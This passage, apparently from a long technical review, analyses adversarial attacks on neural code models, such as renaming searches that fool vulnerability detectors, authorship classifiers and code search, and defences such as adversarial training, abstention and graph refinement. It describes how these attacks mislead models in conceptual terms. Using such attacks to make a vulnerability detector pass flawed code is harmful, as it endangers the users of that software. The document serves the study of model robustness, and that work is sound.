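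Sampling also limits the harder test that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, in which the attacker applies five transformations in a row. For each method, they tried 10 random sequences out of 32,768 because more would have taken too long. For the adversarially trained LSTM on csn/java, trying 10 sequences lowered F1 by 8.1 points, 30 by 9.9 and 50 by 10.4. They conclude that the attack levels off quickly. But 50 draws have only a 5% chance of including one of the most harmful 0.1% of sequences, so a rare and much more harmful sequence could still exist.

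### Attacking models after adversarial training

A better check is to run a new search against the finished model, ideally one stronger than the search used in training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, using a renaming attack called RNNS. It collects variable names from real code and represents each one as a vector. After finding a name that lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, it moves further in the same direction and tries the 60 names nearest to that point. It needs only the model's output probabilities.

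They attacked three CodeBERT models that ALERT's developers had fine-tuned on adversarial examples. The table compares attack success rates on these models and on ordinary CodeBERT models. It also includes the 2020 renaming search by Zhang, Li and colleagues.

| Task | Attack | Ordinary model | Adversarially fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate code | RNNS | 46.5% | 12.9% |
| Finding duplicate code | 2020 renaming search | 39.7% | 28.2% |
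| Authorship attribution | RNNS | 73.4% | 51.9% |
| Authorship attribution | 2020 renaming search | 64.7% | 43.3% |
| Vulnerability detection | RNNS | 69.2% | 95.4% |
| Vulnerability detection | 2020 renaming search | 50.5% | 92.2% |

The fine-tuned models resisted both attacks better on two of the tasks, so some of the protection was real. In vulnerability detection, nearly every attack on the fine-tuned model succeeded, so it had little protection left. This doesn't show that fine-tuning made the model more fragile, because the ordinary and fine-tuned models came from different research groups.

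Training on examples from RNNS worked better. It cut that attack's success rate against CodeBERT to 40.5% in vulnerability detection and 19.8% in authorship attribution. Approximate robustness in vulnerability detection rose from 20% to 39%. The gains varied by attack, however. On a task that sorts Java programs by the problem they solve, RNNS's success rate fell from 75.1% to 19.7%, but ALERT's fell only from 50.5% to 42.9%.

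An even stronger attack produced a much worse result for vulnerability detection. *XOXO* (2025), a paper on attacks against coding assistants, introduces GCGS, a renaming search guided by the model's confidence. Against an ordinary CodeBERT model, GCGS succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 74.0% for RNNS and 56.5% for the 2020 renaming search. The model's accuracy was 62%, so its approximate robustness was 27% against the 2020 search and 4% against GCGS. Changing the test attack therefore affected measured robustness more than adversarial training did for any network in the type-inference study.

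The researchers then used GCGS to generate one altered version of each training program, added these to the original data, fine-tuned the models and ran GCGS again. It succeeded against 99.4% of CodeBERT's correct answers and 99.9% of GraphCodeBERT's. Only CodeT5+, a more recent transformer for code, became harder to attack. Its success rate fell from 97.8% to 87.4%, and the average number of attempts rose from 177 to 444. However, the researchers searched for training examples only once, and repeating the search during fine-tuning might have worked better.

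*Vulnerable Code Search* shows most directly how a fixed test can mislead. The paper tests its fine-tuned models with two fixed attacks and with another that uses those models' gradients. Under attack, the original model's similarity score between a question and a manipulated piece of code rose by 39.9 points. For the model fine-tuned on both adversarial and ordinary search data, a fixed attack raised the score by only 4.0 points, an apparent 90% reduction, but the gradient-based attack raised it by 34.7 points, a reduction of 13%.

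The version fine-tuned only on adversarial examples held up much better, with a rise of 7.1 points under the new attack. But this training also made it poor at its main task, search. Its mean reciprocal rank on ordinary questions fell from 72.4 to 34.1.

Researchers still use fixed tests. Duan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on Strike's examples improved performance against several attacks, but they measured this on altered programs prepared in advance. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* reports that detectors usually do best when the training and test examples come from the same attack, so testing on the training attack can also overstate a model's robustness.

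### The part of the disagreement that remains

The method-naming gains persisted under a stronger attack of the same general kind. When the attacker applied five gradient-filled transformations in a row, the ordinary LSTM's average F1 fell to 12.1, while the adversarially trained one scored 29.7. That gap of almost 18 points is larger than the 14 points under a single transformation. The gain is therefore not just a product of a weak test, although the scores could still fall under a search as thorough as GCGS, which nobody has tried on these models.

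The two studies can be roughly compared by the share of the performance drop under attack that adversarial training removed, setting aside performance on unmodified code. For method naming, the table shows averages over the four datasets under the gradient attack with one transformation.

| Study and model | Training search | Loss before | Loss after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type inference, LSTM | random | 43.3 | 35.6 | 18% |
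| Type inference, GGNN | random | 34.6 | 28.2 | 18% |
| Method naming, LSTM | random tokens | 13.6 | 8.9 | 35% |
| Method naming, LSTM | gradient tokens | 13.6 | 5.6 | 59% |
| Method naming, code2seq | random tokens | 17.2 | 14.8 | 14% |
| Method naming, code2seq | gradient tokens | 17.2 | 12.3 | 28% |

On this scale, code2seq trained with random tokens did no better than the two type-inference networks that gained the most, so the better search plausibly explains its larger gain with gradient tokens. But even with random tokens, the LSTM reduced its loss by about twice as large a share as the LSTM in type inference did, so a better search cannot be the whole explanation.

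Some of that factor of two may still come from differences in how thoroughly each test searched. Suppose adversarial training reduces the share of modifications that fool a model on a given sample from 1% to 0.3%. With eight random tries, the chance of a successful attack falls from 7.7% to 2.4%, which looks like a large improvement. With 1,300 tries, it falls only from nearly 100% to 98%. The type-inference test was much more thorough.

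Scoring both tasks by fully correct answers, with the same number of tries and the same kind of search, would remove these differences. Any remaining gap would have to come from the tasks themselves, the changes allowed, the amount of training data or the network architecture.

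## Why LSTMs, graph networks and transformers gain different amounts

In type inference, adversarial training increased robustness by between 0.2 points (for the GCN) and 7.0 points (for the LSTM). In method naming, the LSTM gained more than twice as much as code2seq. Some of these differences have plausible explanations, but neither study tested those explanations, and several of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

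### How firm the differences are

Bielik and Vechev reported a standard deviation over three runs with each median score. Dividing it by $\sqrt{3}$ gives a rough standard error, which is how much the score would typically vary if someone repeated the three runs. The standard error of a gain combines the standard deviations before and after adversarial training, $s_0$ and $s_1$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_0^2 + s_1^2}{3}}$$

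For the LSTM, both standard deviations are 1.3, so the standard error is 1.1 points.

| Network | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | Gain in robustness | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| GGNN | 0.4 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| DeepTyper | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| GNT | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GCN | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The LSTM, the GGNN and the GNT very probably became more robust. DeepTyper's gain is less than two standard errors from zero, and the GCN's true gain could be several points in either direction. After adversarial training, the best and worst of the three GCN runs must have been at least five points apart, so other seeds could have given a noticeably different result.

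These standard errors are probably too small. A median of three runs varies more than their mean, and three runs give only a crude estimate of a standard deviation. All the runs also used the same 1,000 test programs, so the standard errors don't include the variation from choosing different programs.

The uncertainty in the difference between two gains is calculated the same way. The LSTM gained 4.4 ± 1.2 points more than the GNT and 6.8 ± 2.2 more than the GCN. The GGNN gained 3.2 ± 1.1 more than the GNT and 5.6 ± 2.1 more than the GCN. Five networks make ten pairs, so one pair could easily differ by two standard errors by chance. The LSTM's lead over the GNT is therefore fairly well supported, and the other three differences are less well supported.

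The results do not show that the LSTM gained more than the GGNN (the difference is 1.2 ± 1.4 points), or how DeepTyper, the GNT and the GCN rank. DeepTyper may belong with either group, since its gain was 4.3 ± 2.0 points smaller than the LSTM's and 3.1 ± 1.9 points smaller than the GGNN's.

Of the two networks with large gains, one takes sequences as input and the other takes graphs. The networks with small gains also include both kinds, so these results do not show that either kind generally responds better to adversarial training.

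For method naming, Ramakrishnan and colleagues report one score per model and dataset, with no standard deviations. The LSTM gained more than code2seq on all four datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall difference. The difference ranged from 1.7 points on java-small to 13.2 on csn/python. The two models also came from separate code bases, and the LSTM trained for 10 epochs while code2seq trained for 20, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

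### How much of the program can reach a prediction

Bielik and Vechev attribute the small gains partly to how much of the program can influence each prediction. They did not test whether this also explains why some networks gain more than others, and the LSTM's large gain is evidence against that.

The three graph networks allow a closer comparison because they receive the same graph. It contains the edges of the syntax tree, edges between uses of the same variable, and edges between return statements and their function. Renaming a variable changes the labels on some nodes but none of the edges. How far the effect spreads depends on how many steps the network takes.

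One extra step can reach much more of a file. The C# graphs of Allamanis and colleagues, which have more kinds of edge, average about 7.5 neighbours per node. If every node had exactly that many and no two nodes shared any, three steps would reach about 370 nodes, or a sixth of an average file, and a fourth would cover the rest. In real graphs, neighbourhoods overlap, so the spread is slower.

Half of the nodes in the GNT take three steps or fewer, but the GNT gained about three points less from adversarial training than the GGNN. If a short reach made adversarial training more effective, we might expect the GNT to gain at least as much. This is evidence against reach as the main cause, though the two networks also differ in how they combine messages.

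Bielik and Vechev expect LambdaNet, a graph network for type inference, to be quite robust, though they did not test it. They expect this because its developers wrote a program analysis that keeps only the dependencies between types, so the graph is sparse from the start. Their prediction is about robustness in general, not the gain from adversarial training.

### The number of steps that the GNT learns

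The GNT is the only one of the five networks that learns how many steps to take. After each step, it computes a halting value between 0 and 1 from a node's current vector $s_t$:

$$h_t = \sigma(W_h s_t + b_h)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into that range, and training sets the parameters $W_h$ and $b_h$. The node stops once its halting values add up to at least 0.99 or it reaches a maximum number of steps. Its final vector is an average of its vectors from all the steps, weighted by their halting values, except that the last step's weight is whatever brings the total to 1. If the first three halting values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the node stops at the third step, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

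The halting value depends on the node's vector, which depends on nearby names, so renaming a variable can change both the messages a node receives and the number of steps it takes. The network would then have to learn to keep both stable, which could make adversarial training less effective. This effect on training is a conjecture, and Bielik and Vechev do not propose it.

Before adversarial training, the GNT was less robust than the GGNN, so it had more room to improve. The scores therefore give little support to the opposite argument, that learned stopping had already removed some irrelevant inputs and left less for adversarial training to fix. The comparison includes only a GNT that learns when to stop. Testing one with a fixed number of steps would separate the effect of learned stopping from that of the transformer's attention.

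### How many inputs one change alters

Ramakrishnan and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain code2seq's results. The model reads paths between pairs of leaves in the syntax tree, and one change to the program can alter several paths at once.

A small calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose a method's tree has $n$ leaves, and a variable occupies $m$ of them. The share of leaf pairs that include the variable at least once is

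$$1 - \frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If a syntax tree has 30 leaves and a variable occurs four times, renaming that variable changes 13% of the leaves but 25% of the possible paths between leaves. About 50 of the 200 paths that code2seq samples would change. In the text that an LSTM reads, the sub-tokens would change in only four places, although the LSTM's state carries the effect of those changes to later tokens.

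If this were the main reason for code2seq's difficulties, code2seq should lose more than the LSTM under most of the transformations. The table shows how many F1 points the ordinarily trained models lost on java-small when the attack used a gradient to choose the inserted name or string.

| Transformation | LSTM | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a print statement | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Wrap the body in try/catch | 9.4 | 7.8 |
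| Rename a parameter | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Add dead code | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Rename a local variable | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Rename a field | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Replace `true` or `false` | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a loop | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Code2seq lost more in four cases and less in the other four. Renaming a parameter fits the conjecture, but renaming a field goes against it. Inserting a print statement and adding dead code both put one short statement into the method, yet code2seq lost 10.2 points from the print statement and 2.9 from the dead code. The number of altered paths probably doesn't explain that difference. The content of the new paths probably matters too, since a print statement holds a string that an attacker can fill with misleading words.

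These scores come from ordinary training, so they don't show which kinds of damage adversarial training repaired. A direct test would count the altered paths in each program and check whether adversarial training helps less on programs with many of them. The conjecture also can't explain the type-inference results for the graph networks, because a given change alters the same nodes and edges for all three.

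### Capacity and starting level

The GCN may be too limited to learn robust predictions. Fitting both the original programs and their harmful variants can require a more complicated function than fitting the originals alone. Mądry and colleagues found support for this in image recognition, where small networks could fail to learn anything useful under strong adversarial training, while larger versions became robust.

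All five type-inference networks use vectors of 128 numbers, but their numbers of weights differ. In its standard form, a GCN layer has one 128 × 128 matrix, which holds 16,384 weights. The gated unit of a GGNN has six such matrices, and an LSTM has eight for each direction if each direction has its own 128 numbers. The GCN is also four points less accurate than the next least accurate network, so it may have too little capacity even for ordinary training.

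Bielik and Vechev did not vary the size of the GCN, so this explanation is also a conjecture, and at best it accounts for only that network. Greater capacity did not reliably bring a larger gain. The GNT is the most accurate of the five models and DeepTyper contains two LSTM layers, but both gained less than the plain LSTM.

Starting robustness might also matter, because a network that starts with more breakable answers has more to gain. The LSTM started lowest, at 44.9%, and gained the most, but the GGNN started more than seven points higher and gained almost as much. The next table shows each network's gain divided by its breakable answers before adversarial training (its accuracy minus its robustness).

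| Network | Starting robustness | Breakable answers | Gain as a share of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.9% | 43.3% | 16% |
| GNT | 47.4% | 41.9% | 6% |
| GCN | 49.1% | 33.5% | 1% |
| GGNN | 52.1% | 34.6% | 17% |
| DeepTyper | 52.4% | 36.0% | 8% |

The GNT had nearly as many breakable answers as the LSTM but gained less than half as much, so starting level can't explain the difference between their gains, which is the contrast best supported by the data. Method naming shows a similar pattern. Before adversarial training, code2seq lost more F1 points to the attack than the LSTM did, but it recovered fewer of them after training.

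### What the GNT can and cannot represent

The GNT's small gain does not show how well adversarial training works for transformers such as CodeBERT. The GNT is small, works on a graph and was trained from scratch on 1,000 programs, whereas CodeBERT reads a sequence of tokens and has 125 million pre-trained parameters. Pre-training could help by teaching a model several ways to reach an answer, or hurt by teaching it to rely on common names.

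Recent studies compare the robustness of many pre-trained models but mostly leave out adversarial training. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, fine-tuned seven such models to identify who wrote a program. To test robustness, they had GPT-4o rewrite solutions by 198 programmers on LeetCode, a programming practice site, using 28 instructions such as turning a for loop into a while loop or removing comments. They submitted all 114,016 rewritten programs to LeetCode and kept the 35,498 that still worked and made only the requested changes.

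The table shows how often the rewrites succeeded on programs that all six listed models had attributed correctly, so each model was tested on the same set.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Success rate of the rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66% | 11.0% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66% | 11.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66% | 11.8% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60% | 13.4% |
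| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74% | 19.2% |

The four smallest models were the most robust to the rewrites. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute this to the features each model uses. They estimated how much each token contributed to a prediction and grouped the tokens into 14 categories, such as comments, operators and identifiers. The smaller models relied on many categories and the larger ones on only a few, so a rewrite that altered one of those few would hurt a larger model more.

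The evidence doesn't fully support this explanation. Half of the rewrites alter 11 or more of the 14 categories, which leaves little unchanged code for a small model to rely on. The researchers did not change which features a model used and then measure the effect. DeepSeek-Coder also differs from CodeBERT in its kind of transformer and its pre-training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

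Comparing CodeBERT with ContraBERT_C isolates the effect of pre-training better, because the two models have the same architecture and size. ContraBERT_C had further pre-training with contrastive learning on renamed and reordered programs, and the attack success rate against it was 2.4 points lower. The difference between GraphCodeBERT and ContraBERT_G was only 0.6 points. Pre-training can therefore change robustness a little without a change in architecture.

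The attack in this study was also weak, because GPT-4o did not search for the rewrite most harmful to a particular model. ALERT, which does search for harmful names, succeeded 67% to 80% of the time on the five models the researchers tested it on, compared with 18% to 25% for GPT-4o's renamings. They could not use ALERT on DeepSeek-Coder because it needs a model that has learned to fill in missing words. Their finding about size comes from the weaker attack, and a stronger one might change the ranking.

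Code Llama, with 7 billion parameters, did worst in the full set of rewrites, at 56.6%. The researchers had enough memory to train only 0.24% of its weights, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of size. The next worst, at 42.2%, was PbNN, an older model that, like code2seq, reads syntax-tree paths. That fits the conjecture about paths, but PbNN also had no pre-training and identified only 32% of the authors correctly.

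### Accuracy and size are poor guides to robustness

In the authorship study, the most accurate of the fully fine-tuned models was the easiest to mislead. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no such pattern in vulnerability detection. It compared six large language models with UniXcoder under attacks such as misleading renaming and code that falsely appears to make an input safe. UniXcoder had the best F1 score on unmodified code, about 0.85, and was the second most robust. Its accuracy changed by about 6.1% on average, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o, 18.7% for Llama 4 and 19.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

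Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness in this task is unrelated to performance on unmodified code. Seven models are too few to establish that firmly, especially since all six language models scored between 0.61 and 0.66. The comparison with UniXcoder also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training, because UniXcoder had been fine-tuned on the same dataset, while the language models answered from a prompt without any examples.

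The relative change in accuracy is also a flawed measure because a model that already gives many wrong answers has fewer correct ones to lose. GPT-4o's accuracy on C++ code rose by 6.7% under attack, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to its low accuracy on the unmodified code in one of the tests.

In code translation, the large language models were usually more robust than smaller transformers such as CodeT5 and PLBART. They lost a smaller share of their performance under loop and condition rewrites, and did better against three of four more disruptive attacks, which rearranged or deleted parts of the syntax tree. The smaller models did better when the attack altered function signatures. This is roughly the reverse of the authorship result, so neither study supports a general rule about size. The smaller models' scores came from earlier papers, so the comparison is less controlled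 than a direct test.

*Vulnerable Code Search* provides newer evidence that size alone gives little protection. Its attack used CodeT5+ to choose names, but the same names also worked against Nomic-embed-code, a search model about 60 times larger. When the attack altered a tenth of the irrelevant code for each question, mean reciprocal rank fell from 83.0 to 6.0 for Nomic-embed-code and from 74.1 to 1.8 for CodeT5+.

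The attack also worked on general-purpose language models that had to pick the function matching a description. Altering two of the wrong candidates lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on Python from 96% to 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 95% to 79%.

Part of this transfer comes from the search task. The attack favours new names that resemble words in the question, and in code search such words are good evidence of a match. Removing this preference from the attack cut the average rise in similarity score from 39.3 points to 22.7 for Nomic-embed-code, but only from 38.9 to 30.9 for CodeT5+. Models of different sizes seem to rely on matching words, and this may be due more to their task and training data than to their architecture.

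### Robustness before training and the gain from it

None of these comparisons shows which model would gain most from adversarial training. A fragile model might improve quickly because it makes simple mistakes, or barely improve because it cannot use better evidence.

In type inference, adversarial training moved the LSTM from last to third in robustness, and the GGNN overtook DeepTyper to become the most robust. Anyone who chose the most robust network after ordinary training would have missed the GGNN.

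Some evidence suggests that gains differ even among pre-trained transformers. *XOXO* fine-tuned three, and only CodeT5+ became harder to attack. The three models differ in size, design and pre-training, so this result does not identify the cause.

### Holding everything but the architecture equal

To test the effect of architecture, researchers would train an LSTM, a GGNN, a graph transformer and a sequence transformer on the same programs, samples and labels. They would adjust each network's width to match parameter counts and put equal effort into tuning each one's training settings. Including method naming as a second task would also fill a gap in the study by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which left graph networks to future work.

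The effect of pre-training should be tested separately by running the experiment twice, once with every network starting from random weights and once with every network first trained to fill in missing tokens from the same collection of code. If the sequence transformer gained more only in the second version, the advantage would come from how it uses pre-training, and the GNT's result would be a poor guide to models like CodeBERT.

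A fair comparison would allow the same changes to the code for every network and run each model the same number of times during the attack, in both training and testing. The test has to search for new adversarial examples against each trained network, because reusing examples found on one architecture would favour the others. The code-search attack, for example, did more damage to the model used to choose the names. Gradients may also be more informative for some architectures than for others, so researchers should repeat the test with a search that doesn't use them.

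Three runs per network are too few to compare gains reliably. With as much variation between runs as Bielik and Vechev found, about nine runs of each network under each kind of training would give an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference between two networks' gains. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 20 runs. Doing that many is practical for networks as small as theirs but would take a lot of compute for pre-trained models.

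Smaller changes within one architecture could test the individual explanations. Training the GGNN with two, four and eight steps would vary how far information travels through the graph without changing how the network processes messages, whereas removing edges would change the graph. A GNT with a fixed number of steps would test the effect of learned stopping, and a wider GCN would test the effect of capacity. To test the effect of initial robustness, researchers could save each network at several points during ordinary training and begin adversarial training from versions that are equally robust.

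## Whether abstaining and reading less of the program make adversarial training effective

In addition to adversarial training, Bielik and Vechev let the network abstain and removed irrelevant parts of the program from its input. A GGNN that used both additions and answered on every sample reached a robustness of 67.0%, compared with 57.9% after adversarial training alone. They also report 99.98% for a GNT that abstained on about 70% of the samples, but most of that score comes from not answering.

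It is less clear that the additions made adversarial training itself more effective. A network that reads less of the program may be harder to mislead regardless of how it was trained, and Bielik and Vechev do not report testing the smaller input without adversarial training.

### How a model learns to abstain

The model gets a tenth label, "abstain", next to the nine types. Its loss on a sample whose correct type is $y$ is

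$$\ell = -\log\big(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}\big)$$

where $p_y$ and $p_{\text{abstain}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the correct type and to abstaining, and $o$ is a weight that sets how much a correct answer is worth. Ordinary training uses $-\log p_y$, which leaves no way to lower the loss except by answering correctly.

Suppose the model gives the correct type a probability of 0.6, wrong types 0.1 and abstaining 0.3. With a weight of 9, the loss is −log(5.7), or −1.74. Abstaining completely would give a loss of 0, which is higher, so training pushes the model to answer. With a weight of 1, the loss is −log(0.9), or 0.11, so abstaining completely would be better.

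The weight $o$ also determines how sure the model must be to guess rather than abstain. Suppose the best guess for a certain kind of code is right a share $m$ of the time. If a model that always abstains on that code moves a small probability $\epsilon$ to that guess, its average loss changes by about $\epsilon(1 - mo)$, so the loss falls only if $m$ is greater than $1/o$. The guess must be right more than 11% of the time with a weight of 9, 50% with a weight of 2, and 80% with a weight of 1.25.

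At a weight of 1, a model that never answers has the lowest possible loss, but a fully confident correct answer has the same loss. Training therefore starts with a weight of 9, the number of types, so that the model first learns to answer. The weight then falls gradually to 1, so that the model keeps only the answers it is certain of. If the user accepts some errors, the weight stops slightly above 1, just before the model would stop answering.

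After training, the user sets a threshold $h$, and the model answers only if $1 - p_{\text{abstain}}$ is at least $h$. With a higher threshold, the model answers less often and makes fewer mistakes.

Learning to abstain on the original programs does not make a model robust. The model in the colour-code example could already abstain, yet renaming one parameter still made it give wrong answers with confidence. Bielik and Vechev therefore use the new loss inside the adversarial objective, so that the model also learns when to abstain on altered programs.

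### Choosing which parts of the program to keep

The second addition, representation refinement, removes edges from the program's graph. A graph network passes information only along edges, so renaming a node cannot affect the prediction if no path leads from that node to it. For example, to predict the type of `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)`, the network might need only the function's name and the number of arguments.

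The method finds the relevant nodes by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each node's input vector. A node's score is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries, scaled so that all the nodes' scores sum to 1. Nodes that score above a chosen threshold count as relevant.

The method then selects which types of edge to keep, and the network keeps either every edge of a type or none. An edge's type combines the kind of connection, the kind of node it leaves and the kind of node it enters, such as a syntax-tree edge from a number to a multiplication. Types don't include names or values, so renaming a variable can't change which edges remain. If the choice of edges depended on the whole program, an attacker could influence that choice from anywhere in the file, and so could again affect the prediction from anywhere.

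Bielik and Vechev treat the choice as a problem of sending flow through a network of pipes. Every relevant node sends out an amount of flow equal to 100 times its score, rounded down, and all of it must arrive at the node where the model makes its prediction. Each type of edge has a capacity, and the goal is to keep the total capacity as small as possible:

$$\min \sum_q c_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le f_{st} \le c_{q(s,t)}, \qquad r_v + \sum_s f_{sv} = \sum_t f_{vt}$$

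Here $c_q$ is the capacity of edge type $q$, $f_{st}$ is the flow from node $s$ to node $t$, and $r_v$ is the flow that node $v$ itself adds, which is negative at the prediction. The first condition limits the flow along an edge to the capacity of its type. The second makes the flow entering a node, plus $r_v$, equal to the flow leaving it. Because all the quantities are whole numbers and the conditions are linear, this is an integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The network then discards every edge type whose capacity is zero.

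Their paper works through a small tree with seven edge types. The prediction is at node 1, which has a score of 0.3, and the only other relevant node is node 6, with a score of 0.7. Node 1 needs no path to itself, so the program only has to send 70 units from node 6. The cheapest route goes through node 3:

| Edge | Kinds of node it connects | Flow | Capacity of this type | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
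| 6 → 3 | D to B | 70 | 70 | yes |
| 3 → 1 | B to A | 70 | 70 | yes |
| 5 → 2 | B to A | 0 | 70 | yes |
| 1 → 2 | A to A | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 → 3 | A to B | 0 | 0 | no |

The edge from node 5 to node 2 carries no flow but stays because it has the same type as the edge from node 3 to node 1. It is harmless here because nothing now leads from node 2 to node 1, and the branch below node 2 no longer affects the prediction.

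The real program includes all the training graphs at once, with one shared capacity for each edge type. A type counts only once even if a route uses it twice, so the solution favours a few types that are useful in many places. The stated aim is to minimize the number of edges kept, but the program does not do this directly. It also does not check that the model's loss stays the same, which keeping a path from every relevant node is meant to ensure.

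Refinement also depends on abstention. A model that must answer every sample needs weak clues for the hard ones, so refinement would have to keep most of the edges to preserve accuracy. If the model can abstain on those samples, refinement can remove the edges that carry the weak clues.

### Combining the parts and training several models

Training begins without an attack, to find out quickly which samples the model can answer with confidence. The method refines the graph, trains the model adversarially on the smaller graph, and repeats these two steps until the graph stops shrinking.

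A smaller graph also makes the inner search easier, because fewer positions can affect the answer. If only one variable with 1,000 possible names still matters, the random search would try roughly a fifth to a third of those names during training, whereas for a full file it tries almost none of the possible combinations. This is the best reason to expect refinement to improve adversarial training itself rather than just add a separate benefit.

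One refined graph cannot suit every prediction. The type of `parseInt` doesn't depend on its arguments, but the network has to read the second argument, `radix`, to infer that argument's type. Bielik and Vechev therefore train a sequence of models. The first predicts types only for the samples where it is confident. The method writes the correct types into the program at those positions, removes those samples from the training data, and trains a second model on the rest, with its own refined graph. The sequence ends when a new model abstains on every remaining sample.

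Later models can use the predictions of earlier ones. Once the program contains the type of `parseInt`, a second model can learn that `v` in `v = parseInt(...)` has the same type as the right-hand side, without depending on the names of either. But if a change to the program makes the first model abstain on `parseInt`, the second may lose the evidence it needs to predict the type of `v`.

In the final version of the paper, a single model made predictions for 17% to 20% of the samples, and a sequence of models did so for about 30%. To cover every sample, the method trains one more model, with no accuracy requirement, on the remaining samples.

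### What the full method achieved

The table compares results per 1,000 test samples. The third column counts answers that were right on the original program but became wrong under at least one tested change. The fourth column counts samples where the model instead withheld a correct answer under at least one change.

| Network and training | Right under every tested change | Right, then wrong | Right, then withheld | Wrong from the start | No answer |
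|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGNN, ordinary | 521 | 345 | – | 134 | – |
| GGNN, adversarial only | 579 | 282 | – | 139 | – |
| GGNN, full method, always answers | 670 | 207 | – | 123 | – |
| GNT, full method, may abstain | 264 | under 1 | 29 | under 1 | 707 |

When the GGNN has to answer every sample, the full method reduces the number of breakable answers by 40% compared with ordinary training, while adversarial training alone reduces it by 18%. Accuracy is 87.7%, about a point higher than after ordinary training, so the gain in robustness did not lower accuracy. The GGNN still fails on a third of the samples.

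The GNT's 99.98% robustness score counts abstentions as robust, so a model that never answers would score 100%. On the unmodified programs, the GNT correctly answered 29.3% of the samples, and 90.0% of those answers stayed correct under every tested change. The GNT's answers were therefore correct both before and after every tested change for about 26% of all samples (0.900 × 0.293).

After adversarial training alone, the GNT gave such answers for 50.0% of the samples, so the abstaining version lost almost half of them. But a user can trust nearly every answer that remains, since the changes tested could produce a wrong answer on only about 24 of the 121,153 test samples. The networks that always answer give no such indication of which answers will stay correct under those changes.

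Some of the remaining answers are also easy, because constants count as samples and labelling `16` a number takes little understanding. The abstaining model answered five of the 12 positions in the colour-code function, and two of those five were constants. The figure of 26% of samples therefore probably overstates the model's coverage of the types a programmer would want to know.

The models can answer more samples if they are allowed a few mistakes. In the earlier version of the paper, lowering the required accuracy from 100% to 99% raised the share of samples answered from 24.1% to 38.75%, and robustness fell from 99.99% to 99.60%. Most of the additional failures were samples that the models got wrong even when the code was unmodified.

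The two test samples that the stricter version got wrong contained code structures that were absent from the training programs and that none of the allowed modifications could produce. It did not abstain on either sample. This fits Risse and Böhme's concern that robustness may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of change, although two samples are very little evidence.

### Which part did the work?

The final version of the paper does not test the components separately, but the earlier version has a partial comparison. All the models below had to reach 100% accuracy on the samples they answered, and the attack tried 230 modifications per sample.

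| Model and components | Right on unmodified code | Of these, right under every tested change | Share of all samples | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, abstention | 8.51% | 0.13% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| LSTM, abstention and adversarial training | 8.67% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| Graph transformer, abstention | 2.51% | 14.44% | 0.4% | 99.9% |
| Graph transformer, abstention and adversarial training | 2.03% | 28.94% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
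| Graph transformer, full method | 24.10% | 95.86% | 23.1% | 99.99% |

The robustness column barely helps compare these models. The LSTM with abstention scores 99.9% there, even though it stayed correct under every change for only about one sample in 9,000. The column before robustness separates the models much better.

Adversarial training doubled the share of the graph transformer's correct answers that survived the attack, but the surviving answers were still well under 1% of all samples. The full method raised the share to 23%. Refinement is the likely explanation, since neither abstention nor adversarial training had produced a similar gain, but the full method also trained five models in sequence, which could account for part of the increase.

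The comparison lacks a model with abstention and refinement but no adversarial training, so the results don't show whether refinement makes adversarial training much more effective, as Bielik and Vechev argue. If such a model kept correct answers for only 5% of the samples, their explanation would hold. If it kept them for 20%, adversarial training would be contributing little, and the benefit would come from reading less of the program.

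### What the method costs

Training each model in the sequence requires the answers of the one before it, so the models can't be trained in parallel. In the earlier version of the paper, the 100% accuracy requirement took five models and the 99% requirement took 12, and each model went through repeated refinement and adversarial training. That much training is practical for networks this small, but probably not for large language models.

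Refinement also works only for networks that read a graph, which excludes the LSTM and transformers that read code as plain text, such as CodeBERT. Refinement could be extended to a transformer in which each token attends only to tokens connected to it in a program graph, but a model pre-trained without that restriction would probably need retraining.

Bielik and Vechev tested the method only on type inference, which suits it unusually well. Writing earlier predictions into the program helps only if the model makes several predictions about the same program. Method naming and vulnerability detection usually require one prediction per function, so a second model would have no earlier predictions to use, although it could still have its own refined graph.

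Abstaining is also a bigger problem in some tasks than in others. A programmer can supply a missing type in a few seconds, but if a vulnerability detector abstains, someone has to read the function or let it through unchecked. An attacker who can't make the detector classify flawed code as safe may still be able to make it abstain. In the type-inference test, changes to the program made the GNT abstain in about one in ten cases where it had answered correctly.

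### Giving a language model only part of the code

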